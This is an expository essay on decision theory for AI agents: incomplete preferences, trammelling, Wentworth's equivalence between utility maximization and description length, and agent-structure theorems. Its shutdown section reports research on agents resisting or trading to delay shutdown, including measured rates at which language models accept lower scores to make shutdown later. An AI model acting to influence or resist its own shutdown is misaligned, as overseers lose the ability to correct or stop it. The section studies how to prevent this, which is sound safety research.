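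The theorems assume that the agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, assigns exact probabilities to the events, and keeps the same preferences throughout. Those preferences may be incomplete and even intransitive, but they must not form a loop that includes a strict preference. For an agent that makes a fresh plan at every step, Petersen also has to assume that an event's probability doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This assumption isn't needed for an agent that reasons backwards from the end of the tree.

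Petersen wanted to show both that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losses and that it need not turn into a maximizer. Each choice limits later ones, so the agent might lose its gaps one by one until it acts like a maximizer. Petersen calls this trammelling, and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows the decision tree, or at least the odds of its branches, because everything the agent later does was part of a plan it was free to choose or refuse.

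An agent that faces choices it hadn't anticipated can lose some of its freedom to choose between options that aren't comparable. Someone who chose the album over the egg plus a dollar should refuse a surprise offer to swap the album for the egg alone, even though the album and the egg aren't comparable. Petersen proves a limit on this effect when the options divide into groups, with every pair inside a group comparable and no pair across groups. The agent then remains free to choose between the best options of the different groups, however many surprises come. John and David's menu doesn't divide this way, because cheese is comparable with both pepperoni and anchovy, which aren't comparable with each other. The proof also doesn't cover chance events.

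Wentworth replied that Petersen had defined the problem away. In his view, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens in that first choice. A mathematical result partly supports him. If an agent can randomize among its plans, then any plan that can't be changed to benefit one member without hurting another maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities. John and David's contract maximized such a sum, with David's utility counting double.

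Petersen answered that what an agent happens to pick doesn't show what it prefers. An agent offered the egg, the egg with a dollar, or the album will never take the plain egg but might take either of the others. A utility function can describe that choice by scoring those two equally, but then gives the wrong answer once the album comes with a dollar too. So weights that describe the agent's choice in one problem may fail to predict its choice in the next. I think both are right about their own question, because the agent looks complete to someone watching it carry out one plan but incomplete to someone comparing the plans it might have chosen.

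Wentworth cares about the first view because someone who wants to switch off an AI has to deal with what it actually does. He and Petersen did agree that the question is whether such an agent will refuse to spend resources on moving between two kinds of outcome while still spending them to get better outcomes of each kind, but Petersen's theorems don't settle it.

Wentworth and Thornley and Petersen also mean different things by a gap in an agent's preferences. For Wentworth, an agent with no preference between two options keeps the one it has, which is why his committee gets stuck with mushroom. Thornley and Petersen let the agent choose either option, so a planner can pass through anchovy on the way to pepperoni. One problem with their reading is that an agent with no preference about being switched off might resist at random.

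### Agents that don't mind when they shut down

Wentworth returned to Soares's argument because Thornley had entered a contest with a plan to use incomplete preferences for AI safety. An agent that cares whether it is switched off has a reason to prevent or cause it. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) therefore proposes training agents to have no preference between any two "trajectories", or possible lives, of different lengths. Wentworth and Lorell dismissed the plan ("So much for that idea") because it fails if agents tend to fill in their missing preferences.

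*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025, last revised July 2026) develops the plan. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". An agent might want as many paperclips as possible in a short life and as many as possible in a long one, without preferring either length. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions lead the agent to maximize expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. It acts as if it could not affect when shutdown comes, so it won't give anything up to delay it, which is Thornley's answer to the worry about random resistance. The agent avoids money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it.

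The gaps in an agent's preferences may still be fragile. Thornley acknowledged in 2023 that the agent has no obvious reason to protect them, since filling a gap never leads it to do anything it currently disprefers. He called this a serious limitation.

Training can produce at least some of the behaviour. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. (2025) rewarded simple agents less for repeatedly choosing the same length of life, and the agents learned to vary their choice while still doing their tasks well. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They later found that some of their results were due to the order of the options, and reran the experiments with four larger models.

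The corrected version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, from October 2026, tests whether a model will accept lower scores to make a later shutdown more likely. In one case, a model writing a legal brief will score 3 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late, with a 35 per cent chance of a late shutdown. It can raise that chance to 75 per cent, but its scores then drop to 1 and 7. Its expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, but an agent of the kind Thornley wants would refuse, because it scores lower whether shutdown comes early or late. After ordinary training, the four models made such trades in 86 to 98 per cent of answers. The new training lowered the rate in every model, but only to between 66 and 93 per cent, so none came close to the behaviour that Thornley's theorem describes.

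Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the design gives up too much. If an agent can collect more coins by pressing a button that prolongs its life, a POST agent still presses it only half the time, however many coins are at stake. He also doubts that the problem is as hard as Thornley thinks, because an agent that cares about human wishes would treat a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on is harmful. This loss of coins is hard to avoid, though, because an agent that values a longer life for what it can do with the extra time has a reason to resist shutdown.

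In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task, so no amount of success elsewhere can outweigh disobeying it. This violates the continuity axiom instead of completeness. They also use incomplete preferences to model people who cannot compare two options, but their solution to the shutdown problem doesn't depend on the agent's preferences staying incomplete.

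## Utility maximization as shortening a description

Wentworth's second model starts with an agent that does have a utility function and describes how that agent changes the world. It builds on the idea that optimizing something means pushing it into a small set of states when many others were possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned this idea into a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The measure is the base-2 logarithm of one over the fraction of possible outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the one it achieved. Suppose a building site can end up with a pile of lumber, a half-built house or a finished house, each equally likely if nobody intervenes. A third of the outcomes are as good as the finished house, so reaching it takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of optimization. Two thirds are at least as good as the half-built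 house, so reaching that takes about 0.58 bits.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) looks instead at whether a system recovers from interference. He imagines builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint for a house. If someone sneaks in at night and removes some walls, the builders replace them the next day and still finish the house. Flint calls this an optimizing system because it tends towards a small set of target states from many starting points, despite disturbances. He doesn't separate the thing that optimizes from the thing it optimizes, so a growing tree counts too. Billiard balls in motion don't, because nudging one changes where they come to rest.

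Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* uses Flint's example of building a house, but replaces "a small set of states" with "states that have short descriptions". If a code assigns shorter strings to worlds that contain the house than to worlds that don't, the builders shorten the world's description by turning lumber into a house.

### Codes and probabilities

An efficient code has short strings for common messages. Morse code uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". Suppose a weather station reports sun half the time, cloud a quarter of the time, and rain and snow an eighth of the time each. It can send 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. In each case the length in bits is

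length(x) = −log₂ P(x)

The station sends 1.75 bits per report on average, and no other code for these probabilities does better. This minimum is the entropy of the distribution:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the reports are. It is zero if the weather is always the same and 2 bits if all four kinds are equally likely. Most probabilities give lengths that aren't whole numbers, but encoding many reports together can bring the average length as close to the minimum as one likes.

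If the station moves somewhere with all four kinds of weather equally likely but keeps its old code, it will send 2.25 bits per report, although a new code would need only 2. The extra quarter of a bit is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the cost of describing things that follow distribution P with a code built for distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

It is zero only when P and Q are the same.

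### From utilities to a code and back

Wentworth uses two distributions. M1 gives the probabilities of the outcomes that the agent brings about, and the agent can change it by acting differently. M2 stays fixed and determines the code. The expected description length is

L = −Σ P(x|M1) log₂ P(x|M2)

The agent changes the world to suit the code given by M2, whereas one would usually fit a code to the world, so M2 isn't anyone's forecast. As Wentworth explained to a commenter, M1 is an outside observer's model of the world rather than the agent's own, so the definition also applies to a process with no identifiable optimizer inside it.

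Setting u(x) = log₂ P(x|M2) turns a code into a utility function. Expected utility is then the negative of the expected description length, so maximizing one minimizes the other.

To go the other way, take any utility function over finitely many outcomes, choose a positive number α, and give each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power αu(x):

P(x|M2) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^(αu(x))

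Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. (Wentworth uses e in place of 2, which only rescales α.) Taking logarithms gives

L = log₂ Z − α · EU

Since log₂ Z is the same whatever the agent does, the plan whose outcome has the shortest expected description is also the plan with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the lumber on the building site has utility 0, the half-built house 1 and the finished house 2. With α = 1, the weights are 1, 2 and 4, so M2 gives the three states probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Their descriptions take 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits, so each extra unit of utility saves one bit.

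A state with a short description in this sense needn't be simple. One commenter wanted a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible, and pointed out that there are far more ways to arrange many holes than few. Wentworth replied that walls with many holes may need long descriptions, but the code can give smooth walls even longer ones.

### Whether the agent makes the world match M2

The expected length splits into two parts:

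L = H(M1) + KL(M1‖M2)

The first part measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second how far the distribution of outcomes is from M2. Wentworth concludes that an expected-utility maximizer makes the world more predictable and makes it look like a particular model. Here is how the split works for five plans on the building site:

| Plan | Expected utility | H(M1) | KL(M1‖M2) | Expected length |
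|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumber for certain | 0 | 0 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Half-built house for certain | 1 | 0 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Coin flip between lumber and house | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| Copy M2's probabilities exactly | 1.43 | 1.38 | 0 | 1.38 |
| House for certain | 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The half-built house and the coin flip have the same expected utility, so they have the same expected length, even though the coin flip is less predictable and closer to M2. A utility maximizer that can guarantee the house will always build it, whereas an agent that copied M2 perfectly would leave a pile of lumber one time in seven. So a maximizer does not, in general, make the world match M2.

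One commenter concluded from this that the objective is "all about the entropy term", because an agent free to choose any distribution will put all its probability on the best outcome. Wentworth answered that the KL term still determines which outcome is best. The three plans in the table with a certain outcome all have zero entropy, so they differ only in the KL term.

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* prints the two distributions in the wrong order, as Leon Lang noted in a review on the post's page. In that order, KL(M2‖M1) is infinite for the plan that makes a house certain, because M2 gives lumber some probability and the plan gives it none. An agent minimizing that quantity would choose any plan with a finite value over its best plan.

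### Holding entropy fixed

Wentworth removes the entropy term by redescribing the agent's choice. Suppose an agent can set a variable either by flipping a coin, which has 1 bit of entropy, or by rolling a die, which has 2.58. In the new description, the flip and the roll both always happen, and the agent only picks which result to use. The description of the world includes both results, so its entropy is 3.58 bits either way. The new M2 treats all values of the added variables as equally likely, so they don't affect which plan is best. With entropy fixed, only the KL term is left, and maximizing utility means making M1 as close as possible to M2.

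Lang couldn't see why this always works. Another commenter, Edouard Harris, gave a general construction in which the added variable is independent of the original one, and Wentworth confirmed it. On the building site, the added variable could be a four-sided die that nobody cares about. Each plan loads the die so that the total entropy is 2 bits. If the house is certain, the die is fair and contributes all 2 bits. If the plan copies the old M2, the house contributes 1.38 bits and the die contributes the other 0.62.

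Under the new M2 the die is fair, so describing the roll takes 2 bits under every plan. Subtracting the fixed 2 bits of entropy leaves a KL divergence equal to the old expected length, which is 0.81 bits for the certain house and 1.38 bits for the plan that copies the old M2. The certain house is now closer to the target, but only because the other plan needs a loaded die. No plan matches the new M2 exactly, since that would take 3.38 bits of entropy. After the change, "close to M2" means "has high expected utility". The device therefore makes Wentworth's interpretation correct, but mostly by changing the target that the world has to resemble.

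Physics does provide variables like the die. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved, and someone who sets it to the safe position without knowing its earlier position. By the second law of thermodynamics, the switch's one bit of entropy has to move elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon's state, so the world has improved even though its total entropy hasn't fallen.

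### Utilities without an upper limit

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, asked how the equivalence could hold for an agent that always wants more paperclips. Such an agent's utility has no upper limit, but a description can't be shorter than zero bits.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, answered that higher possible utilities require a bigger world, which takes more bits to describe before anyone optimizes it. If each clip is worth 1, α is 1 and the world has room for ten clips, an empty world takes about 11 bits to describe and a full one about 1, so filling it saves about 10 bits. With room for a thousand clips, the empty world takes about 1,001 bits and the full one still takes about 1, so filling it saves about 1,000.

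If the number of clips has no limit, Z is infinite, and so is the length of every state's description. Wentworth's solution is to ignore Z and compare only the differences in description length. Five clips take one bit less to describe than four, however high the limit is. He noted that hugely negative utilities cause no trouble, since they only push probabilities towards zero, but that Z can be infinite even when utilities are bounded. For example, if every whole number of clips has utility 1, they must all have the same probability, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to one.

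This is enough to compare outcomes, but the differences no longer come from a code that anyone could write down. The equivalence holds literally only if Z is finite, as it always is when there are finitely many outcomes.

### What the number of bits tells us

The commenter localdeity argued that the title of the post is true only in a degenerate sense. Suppose the world has 2^100 possible states and someone likes a random three quarters of them. Satisfying this person shortens the description of the world from 100 bits to 99.58, however much they care about the result. Wentworth considered this a strength of the model, because such a person is easy to satisfy and others give up little by satisfying them. He added that utilities have no natural scale, whereas description length gives a meaningful measure of how large a change is.

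Localdeity replied with the example of ten heavy rocks and a ten-by-ten wall of pigeonholes. Filling the bottom row and filling the top row narrow down the rocks' positions equally, but the top row takes much more work. Wentworth answered that the energy could have shortened descriptions elsewhere, so one has to count the rest of the world too. Localdeity then compared turning one huge stone die to a chosen face with using the same energy to arrange a thousand small dice, which involves far more bits. I think this shows that bits don't measure effort but doesn't undermine the equivalence between shortening a description and maximizing expected utility.

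The free choice of α is a bigger problem for Wentworth's claim about scale. With α = 2 instead of 1, M2 gives lumber, half-built house and house probabilities of 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21. The agent ranks every plan as before, but going from lumber to a house now saves 4 bits instead of 2. A larger α brings the probability of a house closer to 1, and a smaller one brings the three probabilities closer together. The agent's preferences therefore don't determine how many bits a change is worth or which M2 the agent is supposedly aiming at. Starting from a particular M2 avoids this ambiguity, but anyone who starts from a utility function has to justify a choice of α. Yudkowsky's measure doesn't need α because it uses only the ranking of outcomes, though it does need a baseline for how likely they are without optimization.

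The equivalence also doesn't distinguish optimizers from other systems, because one can look at any system's results and then choose a code that gives them the shortest strings. In 2024, Wentworth paired the result with a toy coherence theorem that he hoped would help with this problem. The description-length result is about part of the world being optimized and doesn't require an optimizer. The toy theorem adds one, a policy that acts now to affect states far in the future. Wentworth argued that most systems fit only utility functions about things near them in space and time, so calling a system a maximizer of something far away is a substantive claim. A commenter objected that one could still choose the code for those distant effects after seeing them. That objection holds unless something independent of the system's behaviour limits which codes are allowed.

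So the restatement doesn't predict any new behaviour. Wentworth valued it because it gives a utility function a meaning beyond a preference ordering, and because he considers information theory a firmer basis for probability than coherence arguments. He hoped it would lead to coherence theorems in which the resource that agents waste or save is negentropy (roughly, a lack of disorder) instead of dollars.

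### Active inference and the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation

Wentworth guessed in the post that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had "already said all this". Friston's theory of active inference treats perception and action as two ways to reduce the mismatch between what an agent expects and what it senses. The commenter mattmacdermott compared the equations and found that Wentworth was largely right. Friston's agents choose the policy with the lowest expected free energy. One of its two parts is the expected length of future observations in a code built from the agent's preferences. This is Wentworth's L, and Friston often builds the code by exponentiating a utility function, as Wentworth does.

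The other part rewards policies likely to yield information. Without it, the agent maximizes expected utility. Another difference is that Friston averages over the agent's own beliefs about what will happen, whereas M1 belongs to an outside observer.

The comparison also helps answer Lang's question of why people don't sit in a dark room where nothing happens, if they only want the world to match their predictions. In Wentworth's terms, the room has low entropy, but it is far from an M2 that favours food and company, so its description is long. Lang suggested that people might begin by "predicting" a desirable world and then make it come true, though he wasn't sure he believed it.

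Adele Lopez, another commenter, connected the post with the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, a way of trading beliefs for desires in a decision theory developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. In that theory, one can plot each event as a point, with its probability as the first coordinate and its probability times its utility, sometimes called "shouldness", as the second. The event's utility is then the slope of the line from the origin to its point. A small rotation of the plot changes the probabilities and utilities but keeps the slopes in the same order, so the agent's preferences stay the same.

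Alex Mennen replied that he didn't see the connection. Shouldness multiplies an agent's subjective probabilities by utility, whereas Wentworth turns utility into a distribution without referring to beliefs. The building site example supports Mennen's view, because M2 gives the house a probability of 4/7 whether the agent thinks a house is likely or almost impossible, but the house's shouldness would be very different in the two cases. Both ideas blur the distinction between belief and desire, but they do so with different mathematics.

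### The search for agents with models inside

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, promoted the post to its curated list, calling it a valuable clarification of ideas he had seen elsewhere. In 2022, the alignment researcher Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a selection theorem that the post and its sequels were meant to lead up to. The theorem would show that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. Kwa would pay anyone who proved it before Wentworth did, or who disproved it and proved a weaker claim. The prize would shrink to zero over about a year.

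Wentworth restated the problem in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), adding that the steering must be robust and that showing a system behaves as if it had a model would not count. He wanted the search process to be a separate part that takes in a goal and returns a plan. He also ruled out proofs that work only if the agent can see the full state of its environment. When asked for an update, Kwa could say only that he had heard the prize might move to the website Superlinear. In 2024, *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* reported that a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, had run out of time to find and prove a theorem.

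Other researchers have since proved results about the first half of Kwa's conclusion. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, showed that an agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment if it sees the environment's full state and can handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extended this kind of result to agents that see only part of the state and showed that they need a memory that works something like a set of beliefs. Neither result shows that the agent has the separate search process Wentworth asked for.

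A theorem by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd approaches the problem through entropy. Call a policy blind if its actions don't depend on the state of the environment. The theorem says that

entropy reduction ≤ best blind reduction + I

where I is the mutual information between the environment's initial state and the policy's action, meaning the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The best blind reduction is the largest that any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution.

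*Proof Explained* gives the example of a computer that picks a random string of five bits, which a player tries to guess. A correct guess changes the string to 00000, and a wrong guess leaves it unchanged. A blind policy, which guesses without seeing any of the string, can remove at most 1 bit of entropy. A player who sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. This is 1.17 bits more than a blind policy can remove, so the player's guesses must contain at least 1.17 bits of information about the string, and they actually contain 4 bits.

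*Proof Explained* lists a version for expected utility as further work, but the obvious translation gives no information about what an agent knows. Expected utility is an average over starting states, so some state and action must give the largest gain. Starting from that state, a blind policy that always takes that action does at least as well as any informed policy. The bound therefore holds without the information term.

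Wentworth had asked a similar question about his own measure: how many bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock? He conjectured at most one, but a counterexample suggested that a single observed bit can double the total. The choice of measure matters, and mattmacdermott (2023) reviewed several in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, asking whether optimization could have a universal scale as information does.

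### One code for each committee member

The post doesn't mention committees, but a little algebra extends its equivalence to them. If each member has its own M2, built from its own utility function, then each member vetoes any change that would lengthen its expected description of the world. For the pizza agent, with α = 1, swapping pepperoni for mushroom shortens member one's description by one bit and lengthens member two's by one bit, so member two vetoes the swap.

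Taking a weighted sum of the members' utilities is equivalent to raising each member's M2 to the power of its weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling the product so that its probabilities add up to one. John and David's contract counted David's utility double, so the contract's M2 is proportional to John's M2 times the square of David's. The codes don't help John and David agree on the weights, because each can change how much his M2 counts by choosing a different α.
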